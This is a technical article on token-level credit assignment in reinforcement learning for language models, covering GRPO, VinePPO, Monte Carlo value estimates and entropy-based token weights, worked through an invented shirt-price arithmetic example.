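# Intrinsic and learned signals for token-level credit assignment in language-model reinforcement learning

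## Dividing one reward among many tokens

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of example answers. The model writes a response to a prompt, a checker scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is often a single number for the whole response, such as 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it is wrong. But the model writes the response one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for school arithmetic and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. The credit assignment problem is to work out which tokens earned or lost the reward.

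The most common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives every token of a response the same credit. Some alternatives estimate each token's importance from the output probabilities or internal activations of the model being trained. Others train a second model to predict success or to grade the steps of a solution.

### Text generation as a chain of decisions

The model being trained is the *policy*. Given a *prefix*, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The system draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the prefix, repeating until the policy produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The complete response is called a *rollout*. The checker then gives the rollout an *outcome reward*, R. Intermediate tokens receive no separate reward.

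In reinforcement learning terms, this is a Markov decision process in which the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Unusually, its transitions are deterministic, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Appending a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, whereas a robot that takes the same step twice may end up in two different places. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy's choice of tokens.

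The *value* of a prefix is the expected outcome reward if the current policy continues from there. With rewards of 1 and 0, that is the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer. Write V₀ for the value of the prompt alone and Vₜ for the value after t tokens. The *advantage* of a token is the expected reward once the policy has chosen it, minus the expected reward before the choice. Since the choice leads to exactly one longer prefix, and no reward arrives on the way, the expected reward after the choice is simply the value of that longer prefix:

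Aₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) also equates a token's advantage with the change in value that the token causes, counting the reward as the value of the finished response. If a tool or web page also adds text, the token alone no longer determines the resulting text, and the change in value equals the advantage only on average.

The advantages of all the tokens in a response sum to R − V₀, the reward minus the policy's expected reward at the start, because the intermediate values cancel.

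### An example with invented numbers

A shirt costs 40 dollars. The shop takes off 25 percent and then adds 10 percent tax. The discount brings the price to 30 and the tax adds 3, so the correct answer is 33. Suppose a model gets the discount right but then calculates the tax on 40 instead of 30, adds 4 to 30, answers 34, and receives a reward of 0.

Most tokens in such a response follow almost automatically from the text before them, but five involve a real choice. The numbers below are invented. Probability is what the policy assigned to the token it wrote. Entropy, in nats, measures how widely the policy spread its probabilities at that position, and is zero when one token is certain.

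| Token | Probability | Entropy | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Correct discount step | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| Connective | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.60 |
| "40" instead of "30" as the taxed amount | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| Wrong total, "34" | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.60 |

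The policy solves this problem 60 percent of the time. The correct discount raises its chance of success to 80 percent. The "40" cuts it to 10 percent, because the policy later corrects that slip one time in ten. The wrong total reduces it to zero. The advantages sum to −0.60, which is the reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.60. Uniform credit assigns the full −0.60 to every token, including the correct discount.

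The zeros in the table are realistic. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the advantage of reasoning steps on part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most steps had little or no advantage.

### The policy gradient

Training seeks parameters that raise J, the policy's expected reward. The gradient of J is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, but no one can list every possible response to compute it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard solution. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and this turns the gradient of J into an average that sampled responses can estimate:

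∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | prefix) ]

Here π is the policy, yₜ is the token at position t, and ∇log π is that token's *score*, the direction that makes the token more likely. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this kind, multiplies every token's score by R and averages over samples.

At any prefix, if each possible token's score is weighted by its probability, the sum is the gradient of the total probability. This gradient is zero because the total is always 1. The algorithm can therefore subtract a *baseline* from R, meaning any number that does not depend on the chosen token, without changing the expected gradient. With a positive baseline, a wrong answer with reward 0 lowers the probability of its tokens instead of contributing nothing to the update.

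The natural baseline is V₀. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the earlier standard method, trains a *critic*, a model that predicts value, and usually combines its predictions with the final reward through a formula called generalized advantage estimation. The critic is often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the critic and samples a group of G responses to the same prompt. With Rᵢ for the reward of response i, and R̄ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantage is

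GRPO: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

The leave-one-out method (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

Leave-one-out: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

Both methods apply Aᵢ unchanged to every token of response i.

Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response's tokens, as the argument about scores requires. The group mean includes Rᵢ and so breaks this condition, but the harm is slight. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that Rᵢ − R̄ is exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, and the learning rate can absorb this constant factor. If six of ten answers to the shirt problem are right, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.60 with the group mean and −0.67 with leave-one-out. Dividing the −0.60 by σ gives −1.22.

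Dividing by σ matters more, because σ varies from prompt to prompt. When one response in ten is correct, the correct one receives +3; when half are correct, each correct one receives +1. GRPO in its original form also divides each response's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a difficulty bias from dividing by σ and a length bias from dividing by the number of tokens. The length bias favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones, as *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains. A penalty of −0.60, for example, comes to −0.006 per token over 100 tokens but −0.003 over 200. These divisions keep GRPO from following the gradient of expected reward exactly, whereas uniform credit without them follows it on average.

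### Right on average, noisy in each response

That last claim looks odd beside the table, where uniform credit lowers the probability of a correct step. The explanation is that the credit each token receives has three parts:

R − V₀ = Aₜ + advantages of earlier tokens + advantages of later tokens

The earlier advantages are already fixed when the policy chooses token t, so they act as a baseline and their effect on the gradient averages to zero. The later advantages also average to zero, whichever token the policy chose at t, because an advantage is a deviation from the policy's own average. On average, then, only Aₜ contributes to the gradient for token t.

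The choice between "40" and "30" illustrates this. The value before the choice is 0.80, and "40" has probability 0.2 and leads to a value of 0.10, so "30" must lead to 0.975. The true advantages are therefore −0.70 for "40" and +0.175 for "30". Uniform credit, averaged over many continuations from this point, gives −0.50 for "40" and +0.375 for "30". Both are too high by 0.20, the advantage of the earlier discount step, but the gap between them is correct. Only the gap matters, because making one token more likely makes the other less likely.

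He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove a more general version. Even if every token has a true reward that nobody can observe, a score for the whole response gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, provided the score is the (possibly discounted) sum of those hidden rewards. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start from the same mathematics and describe uniform credit as a "fundamental credit assignment failure". The two results are compatible because the first concerns the average over unlimited responses and the second concerns what a single response can reveal. Real training uses only a handful of responses per prompt, so better credit assignment mainly reduces variance.

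The opening word's true advantage is always 0, but uniform credit gives it +0.40 in the 60 percent of responses that succeed and −0.60 in the rest. This noise averages to 0, but its standard deviation is 0.49, so each response pushes the opening word up or down because of something that happened elsewhere. The same happens to every other token that doesn't affect the outcome. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the part of a token's credit that comes from other tokens "aliased credit", and argues that in long responses its variance can far exceed that of the token's own contribution. Zhang extends the argument to agents that act over many turns, using a scaling argument rather than a measurement to estimate that with 100 turns and a binary reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse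 than in a single turn. Zhang also judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for single responses of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

Larger groups reduce the noise only up to a point. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that as the group grows, GRPO without the division by σ becomes as accurate as an algorithm that knows V₀ exactly. Under a mild assumption, no baseline that depends on the prompt alone does better. A value for every prefix depends on more than the prompt, so this limit does not apply to it, and token-level credit could still do better.

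However, exact credit does not reduce the noise at every choice. For the log-odds of "40" over "30", the average gradient is −0.14 under both methods, but its variance is 0.044 with exact advantages and 0.029 with uniform credit. Under uniform credit, the surplus of 0.20 from the discount step happens to shrink the large gradient on the rarer token. Exact credit reduces noise mostly at tokens like the opening word, where the exact advantage is always zero.

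Mishra and colleagues also offer evidence against uniform credit, but it is weaker. They trained the language model Nemotron-4B on grade-school mathematics and found that its gradients pointed in only about two independent directions, whether the group had 2, 4 or 8 responses. But they varied only the group size. Any credit scheme, uniform or not, yields one combined gradient vector per response, so the result cannot show that uniform credit caused the gradients to point in so few directions.

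### Three variants of the shirt problem

In the *recovered error*, the policy writes "40" as before, then corrects itself and answers 33. The reward is 1, and the last advantage is +0.90 instead of −0.10. The advantages now sum to +0.40, so uniform credit gives +0.40 to every token, including the "40", whose true advantage is −0.70. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) illustrate their method with a similar case in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. Their trained value model penalises only the mistake and rewards the correction.

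The *habitual error* is harder. The policy taxes 40 every time and never recovers, so every value and every advantage is 0. All responses in a group fail, so each reward equals the group mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. Knowing the values exactly would not help. A reader can see that "40" is the mistake, but value measures the expected reward under the current policy, and none of the choices this policy makes change it.

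In the *harmless error*, the response contains a false step that does not change the answer. For example, after applying the discount, the model might claim that taxing the shirt first would give a different total. This is false because 40 × 1.10 × 0.75 is also 33. The model then taxes the discounted price of 30 and answers correctly. If the policy's chance of success is 0.80 both before and after the false claim, the claim has an advantage of 0, although a grader who checks each step for truth would mark it wrong.

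### Intrinsic and learned signals

An *intrinsic signal* is a token score computed from the policy's own probabilities or internal states, with no separately trained predictor. Examples are the token's improbability and the amount by which an adapter (a small set of trainable matrices added to a frozen model) changes the activations at that position. A *learned signal* comes from a predictor trained for the purpose, such as a critic or a *process reward model*. A critic is often a *value head* that outputs one number for each prefix, while a process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a response.

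Many intrinsic scores enter training as *token weights*. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, gives the general form:

credit for token t = wₜ · A, with every wₜ ≥ 0 and the weights summing to 1

A is the advantage of the whole response. Equal weights divide the −0.60 in the shirt example among the five tokens, so each receives −0.12. This is uniform credit on a smaller scale, since GRPO gives every token the full −0.60. Unequal weights can move most of the blame to the "40", but they cannot change the sign of any token's credit, so the correct discount step can receive at best 0 instead of its true +0.20. Unequal weights also lose the guarantee that comes with uniform credit. A weight that depends on the chosen token multiplies the scores unevenly, so they no longer cancel and the expected gradient generally changes. The designer accepts some bias in the hope of reducing noise.

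A critic can give a token positive or negative credit, because the credit is the difference between two predicted values. But the critic is a second predictor to train and run, and its errors pass into the credit.

A learned signal can take the same form as an intrinsic one. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compute token weights that preserve the sign and mean of the response's advantage, as an intrinsic method might. But they derive the weights from the gradients of a trained reward model, kept frozen, so the signal is learned. Their method outperformed GRPO in all four settings they tried, across two model families. He and colleagues raise a question that applies to results like this one: whether the gain comes from finer credit or from the extra information in the second model. A gain from an intrinsic signal is easier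 to interpret because there is no second model.

Neither intrinsic nor learned signals directly measure a token's effect. Zhang classes critics, process reward models and policy ratios as proxies until they have been calibrated against actual continuations or interventions. The simplest such check uses neither kind of signal. The policy completes the response several times from the same prefix, and the evaluator counts how often it succeeds.

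## Measuring a token's effect by sampling continuations

When the policy completes a response K times from the same prefix, the average reward is the *Monte Carlo value* of that prefix, written V̂. To measure a token's effect, an evaluator samples K continuations from just before it and K more from just after it, then subtracts:

estimated advantage of token t = V̂ₜ − V̂ₜ₋₁

In the shirt problem, about 32 of 40 continuations from just before the "40" should end in the right answer, compared with about 4 of 40 from just after it. The estimated advantage is (4 − 32)/40, or −0.70. This estimate is unbiased if the continuations come from the current policy at its usual sampling settings, but it can be very noisy.

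### How many continuations it takes

With rewards of 0 and 1, the average of K rewards has variance V(1 − V)/K. The variances of two independent averages add, so the standard error of the difference is

√( [V(1 − V) + V′(1 − V′)] / K )

where V and V′ are the values before and after the token. The correct discount step raises the value from 0.60 to 0.80, so the bracket is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. For the difference of 0.20 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.10, which takes 40 continuations per prefix. A difference of 0.05 near 0.60 takes about 770, because K grows with the inverse square of the difference. Even these figures are minimums. A true difference of exactly two standard errors passes a two-standard-error test only about half the time, and detecting the discount step four times in five takes about 80 continuations per prefix.

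Large effects can be detected with far fewer continuations. With nine per prefix, the standard error for the "40" is 0.17, so its effect of −0.70 is easy to distinguish from noise. For the discount step, the standard error is 0.21, slightly larger than the effect.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of tokens at which the chance of success suddenly drops, works out the cost of sampling at every position. In a response of T tokens, a continuation from position t runs for about T − t more tokens. N continuations from every position therefore take

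N × T(T − 1)/2 tokens, or roughly N × T²/2

Sampling 40 continuations at each position of a 1,000-token response takes 20 million tokens, as many as 20,000 complete responses of that length. Resolving differences of 0.05 would take about 385 million tokens. By comparison, a GRPO group of eight such responses takes 8,000 tokens.

These totals assume that each batch of continuations estimates both the value after one token and the value before the next. Sharing a batch links the errors in neighbouring tokens' credit. If a batch's estimate is 0.10 too high by chance, the token before it gets 0.10 too much credit and the token after it gets 0.10 too little.

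Testing many tokens also produces false alarms. Among 1,000 tokens with no effect, a two-standard-error test would flag about 45. *Cliff Tokens* uses a z-test, which divides each drop by its standard error, to decide which drops are real without requiring an impractically large N. The test guards against false alarms, but it cannot detect small effects when there are too few samples to reveal them.

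An evaluator can generate fewer tokens by sampling at fewer positions. *TPPO* (2026) checks a PPO critic this way, at fixed relative positions along each response, and notes that the change over an interval does not determine the sign of each token's change within it. In the shirt problem, an interval that covers both the discount step and the "40" shows a change of −0.50, even though it includes a change of +0.20.

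### VinePPO and its test of PPO's critic

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) brought this measurement into language-model training. It keeps PPO but replaces the critic with Monte Carlo value estimates. The method splits each response into reasoning steps, using simple rules such as line breaks, and samples a few continuations from each boundary to estimate the value there. The change in value across a step becomes the advantage of every token in it. Solutions to MATH problems average about eight steps, so the method needs far fewer sampling points than a token-by-token measurement.

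VinePPO outperformed PPO and the other baselines on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It did so up to 3.0 times faster in wall-clock time, despite the extra sampling. It also reached higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which suggests that better credit assignment helped the models generalise, not just fit the training problems faster.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested PPO's value network, which VinePPO replaces. They sampled 256 continuations from each test prefix and treated the average reward, which has a standard error of at most 0.03, as the true value. The network's predictions of these values were biased and often inaccurate, and it ranked alternative next steps from the same prefix barely better than chance.

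The ranking result matters most for credit assignment, because credit within a response depends on telling good next steps from bad ones. A critic can predict values fairly well on average without being able to do this, just by learning that some prompts are easier than others. The finding applies to the critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and does not show that every value head fails this way.

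### Sharing samples across a response

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of sampling points further by placing them where the value is likely to change. It defines a *cutpoint* as a token to which the policy gave a probability below a threshold, set at 0.9 in the experiments. The method starts a new segment after every five cutpoints, samples nine continuations from each boundary, and assigns each segment's advantage only to its cutpoints. In the shirt problem, the wrong total, "34", would receive no advantage because its probability is exactly 0.9, not below it.

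With this method, RhoMath, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, reached 56.7 percent accuracy after training on GSM8K, compared with 45.7 percent for GRPO. Segments of 100 cutpoints did much worse than segments of five, but reducing the number from five to two helped only slightly, so very fine-grained credit added little in this setting.

But most of the 11-point gain may have little to do with sampling. When Guo and colleagues added the probability mask to ordinary GRPO, with no extra continuations, accuracy rose to 53.6 percent. Their own method scored 55.0 percent without the mask. Segment sampling therefore adds 9.3 points when neither method uses the mask and only 3.1 when both do.

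For longer responses, Guo and colleagues sample a tree. The policy writes six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and continues each of those in six more, producing 216 responses to one problem. The value of a node is the average over its children, and a segment's advantage is its value minus the average of its siblings. Every branch also serves as training data, unlike VinePPO's extra continuations. On MATH500, a test set of 500 problems, the method scored 73.6 percent and GRPO scored 62 percent when responses were limited to about 2,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, they scored 84.8 and 84.0 percent. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from reaching answers in fewer tokens, as Guo and colleagues also suspect, and not from solving more problems.

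Other methods build a tree without any extra sampling. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, take the responses that GRPO has already sampled and merge those that begin with identical tokens. The value of a prefix is the average reward of all responses that share it. Their method, TEMPO, adds the change in this value to the usual advantage:

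Âᵢ,ₜ = [ (Rᵢ − R̄) + (Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁) ] / σ

Where no responses diverge, the change is zero and the token receives ordinary GRPO credit. On MATH, Qwen3-4B reached 91.0 percent with TEMPO and 87.6 percent with GRPO, using the same number of sampled responses. The size of the gain is uncertain. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it was 4.6 points in the main comparison but only 0.5 to 2 points in a separate experiment with groups of three to nine responses.

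The formula cannot correct a response's later tokens once the response has separated from all the others, because the value of its prefix is then its own reward. Suppose that four of six responses to the shirt problem are right, and that one of the wrong ones starts with a word no other response uses. Before the division by σ, every token in that response receives −0.67, and the opening word receives a further −0.67, although its true advantage is 0. The "40" receives no extra penalty. The opening word has probability 0.1, so the chance that none of the other five responses would share it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. *LEAF* (2026), which trains models that process speech, builds a similar tree but keeps only prefixes that at least two responses share. Tran and colleagues found that TEMPO behaved much like GRPO on problems with little branching.

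Shapley values, from game theory, are another way to divide the reward among parts of a response. The method adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the expected reward. These averages sum to the total change. Suppose that without the discount step, the "40" slip would also cut the value from 0.60 to 0.10. Adding the discount first gives +0.20 for the discount and −0.70 for the slip. Adding the slip first gives −0.50 for the slip and 0 for the discount. The Shapley values are therefore +0.10 for the discount and −0.60 for the slip. They differ from the advantages because they also average over an order that the policy did not follow.

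Calculating exact Shapley values for n parts requires the value of all 2ⁿ subsets, so practical methods approximate them. *SCAR* (2025) uses scores from a learned reward model and assigns each part's Shapley value as a reward on its last token. It proves that this redistribution leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In *SSVPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) rearrange reasoning steps into alternative chains and measure what each step adds. They report accuracy gains of up to 11.6 percent and up to 18.1 percent fewer tokens across seven benchmarks. Rearranged steps may form text that the policy would almost never write, so these values are a less direct guide to the policy gradient than the change in value where the token appeared.

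### What the difference measures

A token has an effect only relative to some alternative. Zhang defines the effect as the difference in expected reward between the chosen token and a reference token, given the same starting state and the same policy to generate the rest. The effect depends on both the reference and the continuation policy, so a study needs to state them.

For the advantage, the reference is a fresh draw from the policy, which may turn out to be the same token again. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) points out that this overlap shrinks the measured difference, and compares the token only with the policy's other choices. The two quantities have a simple relation. If the policy gave the token probability p, then

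advantage = (1 − p) × (value after the token − average value after the alternatives)

The advantage of the "40" is 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.975) = −0.70, and the advantage of the wrong total, "34", is 0.1 × (0 − 1) = −0.10. Replacing the "34" with another token would always make the answer correct, but its advantage is small because the policy almost always writes it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage of a token with probability p cannot exceed 1 − p in size, which supports Guo and colleagues' decision to ignore high-probability tokens.

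The policy gradient uses the advantage. Using the difference from the alternatives as credit instead would double the expected gradient at the choice between "40" and "30". That difference is more useful for estimating what would have happened if the policy had written something else. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) builds a dataset of such comparisons by appending each plausible next token to the same prefix and sampling continuations from each.

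The estimate depends just as much on the continuation policy. If a stronger model took over after the "40" and corrected the slip nine times in ten, the slip would seem almost harmless. If the current policy always fails, as in the habitual error, sampling provides no signal. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) demonstrated this on the task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced a correct path, and every VinePPO continuation also failed, so training made no progress. On an easier graph, which the model initially solved about 20 percent of the time, VinePPO needed fewer iterations than a version of GRPO, but in these experiments the extra sampling made each iteration roughly five times slower.

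The researchers then had stronger models write the continuations on the hard graph. These models solved the task 65 or 85 percent of the time, and about half or more of the steps now had nonzero advantages. Training still failed, and the responses often collapsed into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the model being trained. Adding easier graphs to the training data worked without any change to the algorithm.

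### Restoring the state

Zhang proves that sampling identifies the effect of choosing one token over another if the evaluator restores the same state before trying each token and keeps the continuation policy, scoring and sources of randomness the same. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of that effect. Reusing the same random numbers for both tokens may change how noisy the estimate is, but it doesn't change the effect being estimated.

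Without restoration, logged text may not reveal even the sign of a token's effect. Zhang's example has a hidden coin that lands on 0 or 1 with equal probability. The visible text is always the same, the agent's action always matches the coin, and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds fit these records:

| Hidden coin | Action taken | Reward received | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
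|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing action 1 instead of action 0 raises the expected reward by ½ in world A and lowers it by ½ in world B. The two worlds produce identical records, so more records of the same kind would not help distinguish them. This problem mainly affects agents that use tools or websites whose state the text does not fully show. For a mathematics problem, the prefix contains everything that determines the policy's next-token probabilities, apart from small numerical differences.

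During generation, a model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. Most studies discard these results and feed the text back in as a new prompt. The computer then adds the same numbers in a different order, and rounding changes the probabilities slightly. These differences are large enough to matter when a researcher measures individual tokens. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this on GSM8K at tokens where the policy's top two choices were close. It estimated each token's effect relative to its best alternative three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored results and once after re-feeding the text.

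In the main experiment, with four continuations per token, the sign of the estimate (positive, negative or zero) changed in 33.8 percent of eligible cases after re-feeding, compared with 15.1 percent when Matteson repeated the measurement from the stored results. Across six configurations and three models, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points to the rate of disagreement. Most changes were to or from exactly zero, and the average shift was close to zero.

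Re-feeding therefore seems to act much like drawing another random sample, because a tiny change in probability switches one token and the continuation then diverges. Averages over many tokens are still largely reliable, but lists of "critical tokens" are less so. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the lists from stored and re-fed prefixes shared only 68 percent of their combined tokens, compared with 84 percent for two runs from stored results. Software that performs the additions in a fixed order removed all the disagreement in a test of 395 tokens, but it runs somewhat slower. It makes the measurement repeatable but does not remove the error from having only four continuations.

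### Checking a token signal

An evaluator can use Monte Carlo values to check any signal that takes less compute on a sample of tokens, then test in training runs whether the signal helps. The procedure below combines the controls that Zhang and Matteson recommend with others that follow from the results above.

1. Fix the reference token, the continuation policy, the number of continuations and the standard for success before looking at any results. Choose some test positions at random, because testing only the tokens that a signal rates highly cannot reveal the ones it misses.

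2. Compare the signal with the Monte Carlo changes in value. Token weights are never negative, so compare them with the size of each change. Repeat some measurements to find out how much agreement the noise allows. If true advantages have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the standard error is also 0.10, even a perfect signal would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measurements.

3. Count how often the final credit has the correct sign, using only tokens whose change in value is clearly larger than the noise. Include the sign of the response's advantage when testing token weights.

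4. Train a control model with the same weights shuffled among the tokens of each response. Shuffling preserves the spread of the weights but destroys the information about where they belong. If the control improves as much as the real method, the signal has not identified the important tokens. A signal that depends on token probability should also beat a plain probability mask, given how much the mask alone helped GRPO.

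5. Match the size of the updates. Weights that sum to 1 shrink the updates, and unequal weights can change their size again. Rescale the methods so that their average gradient norms are equal; otherwise the comparison may only be testing a different learning rate. Keep the model, data, optimiser and sampling budget the same as well, and count the extra continuations in that budget.

6. Repeat every training run with several random seeds and report the spread. Small test sets make this especially important. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, for example, the tree method of Guo and colleagues scored 10 percent and GRPO 3.3 percent at the shortest length limit, a difference of two problems.

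## Weights from the model's output distribution

Sampling continuations measures a token's effect directly, but it takes too much compute to do at every position during training. The policy's next-token probabilities take almost no extra compute, because the policy calculates them whenever it processes a response. They show how many plausible tokens the policy had to choose from at each position, but information about whether its choice helped has to come from the reward for the whole response.

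### Four scores

Entropy is the most widely used score, and Lafuente-Mercado gives formulas for three others. With π for the policy, yₜ for the chosen token and v for each token in the vocabulary, the four are:

- **Entropy:** Hₜ = −Σᵥ π(v | prefix) · log π(v | prefix)
- **Surprisal:** −log π(yₜ | prefix)
- **Entropy reduction:** max(0, Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁), set to 0 for the last token
- **Divergence from the reference model:** |log π(yₜ | prefix) − log π_ref(yₜ | prefix)|

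Surprisal depends on which token the policy samples at a position, but entropy does not. If the policy gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.056, while the surprisal is 0.01 for the likely token and 4.6 for the unlikely one. Entropy at a given prefix is the average surprisal over the policy's choices.

Entropy reduction is large when the policy becomes much more certain right after a token, which often happens when the token selects one line of reasoning. If a nearly forced token follows an uncertain one, the uncertain token's score is almost the same as its entropy. Entropy reduction and entropy differ when uncertain positions are adjacent. In the shirt problem, if the connective (entropy 1.4) directly followed the discount step (0.61), the discount step would score zero.

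Divergence from the reference model shows where training has already changed the policy. If training has halved the probability of "40" from 0.4 to 0.2, the token scores log 2, or 0.69. A harmless word whose probability has doubled gets the same score. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every token scores zero.

Surprisal needs only the log-probability of the chosen token, which GRPO already computes. Entropy and entropy reduction need a sum over the vocabulary at each position, but no extra pass through the model. Divergence needs a pass through the reference model. The original GRPO already includes this pass, because it penalises drift from the reference model. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, drops this penalty, so using divergence weights with DAPO requires an extra pass.

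### Weights, masks and bonuses

To turn scores into token weights, Lafuente-Mercado adds a small constant ε to each score and divides by the total for the response:

wₜ = (scoreₜ + ε) / Σₖ (scoreₖ + ε)

If all the scores are zero, ε makes the weights uniform. The algorithm treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, so it does not adjust the policy just to change them. Lafuente-Mercado argues that such weights can become nearly uniform or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens when training updates only a LoRA adapter.

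A mask gives each token a weight of either one or zero. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) rank all the tokens in a training batch by entropy, give the top 20 percent their full advantage and discard the gradient of the rest.

A bonus adds to the advantage instead of multiplying it. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* uses a rule by Cheng and colleagues as a baseline:

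credit for token t = A + min(α · Hₜ, |A| / κ)

With α = 0.1 and κ = 2, the −0.60 in the shirt problem becomes −0.40 for the opening word and −0.55 for the "40". Thus, in a wrong response, this bonus reduces the penalty on uncertain tokens, whereas entropy weights increase it.

HAPO, the method that He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, propose, adds a term that follows the sign of the advantage:

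credit for token t = A + α · sign(A) · Cₜ

Cₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the token's entropy exceeds the group's average, clipped to ±|A|/φ. High-entropy tokens get more reward in correct responses and a larger penalty in wrong ones. The experiments use α = 0.2 and φ = 2, so no token's credit changes by more than 10 percent.

GTPO, from Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, compares tokens at the same position in different responses. Its token rewards are

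correct response: α₁ + α₂ · d · Hₜ / (sum of Hₜ over correct responses)

wrong response: −α₁ − α₂ · h · (1/Hₜ) / (sum of 1/Hₜ over wrong responses)

Here d and h are the numbers of correct and wrong responses that reach position t, and the experiments set α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.1. GTPO then standardises these rewards to obtain advantages. In wrong responses, it penalises confident tokens most, the opposite of HAPO. Suppose two wrong responses reach position 50, where one has a real choice with entropy 0.5 and the other has a forced token with entropy 0.001. The forced token receives 99.8 percent of the extra penalty, although no other token was likely there.

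### Why near-certain tokens carry little credit

The best argument for these scores is the bound given earlier. With rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage of a token with probability p has magnitude at most 1 − p, so a token with probability 0.999 has an advantage of magnitude at most 0.001. Such tokens are common. Wang and colleagues examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent were above 0.672.

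Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, derive a similar limit for a whole position. They define its *forking value* as the variance of the chance of success over the policy's possible next tokens. This is the average squared advantage at that position, and it splits into two factors:

forking value = C × κ, where C = 1 − Σᵥ π(v)²

C is the probability that two independent draws of the next token differ, and it can be computed directly from the policy's probabilities. κ is half the average squared difference in success between two draws that differ, and estimating it requires continuations. Because κ is at most ½ and C is at most the entropy, the forking value, Cκ, is at most half the entropy. At the choice between "40" and "30", C is 0.32 and κ is 0.38, so the forking value is 0.12, compared with a bound of 0.25.

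He, Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from information theory. They ask how much the next-token probabilities would change if the final reward were known. For example, if the response is known to have failed, the probability that the policy wrote "40" rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The average size of this shift is the mutual information between the token and the reward, which cannot exceed the token's entropy. At this choice, the mutual information is 0.34 nats and the entropy is 0.50 nats.

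In the habitual error, the policy writes "40" every time, so p is 1 and the advantage must be zero under the bound. Entropy and surprisal are also zero, so none of the three can identify the mistake. The scores differ if the policy writes "30" once in a thousand attempts, always succeeds when it does, and always fails otherwise. The rare "30" then has an advantage of +0.999 and a surprisal of 6.9, but the entropy at its position is only 0.008, so an entropy mask would almost certainly discard it. Only 0.8 percent of groups of eight responses would contain such a token.

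The bound also does not show by itself that low-entropy tokens are unimportant as a group, even though it limits the forking value of each one. Zhao and colleagues show that the forking values along a response add up, on average, to V₀(1 − V₀), which is at most 0.25. Suppose half the tokens in a 10,000-token response each have an entropy just under 0.01. Under the bound, each of these could have a forking value of up to 0.005, for a total of 25, which is 100 times the maximum average total for the whole response.

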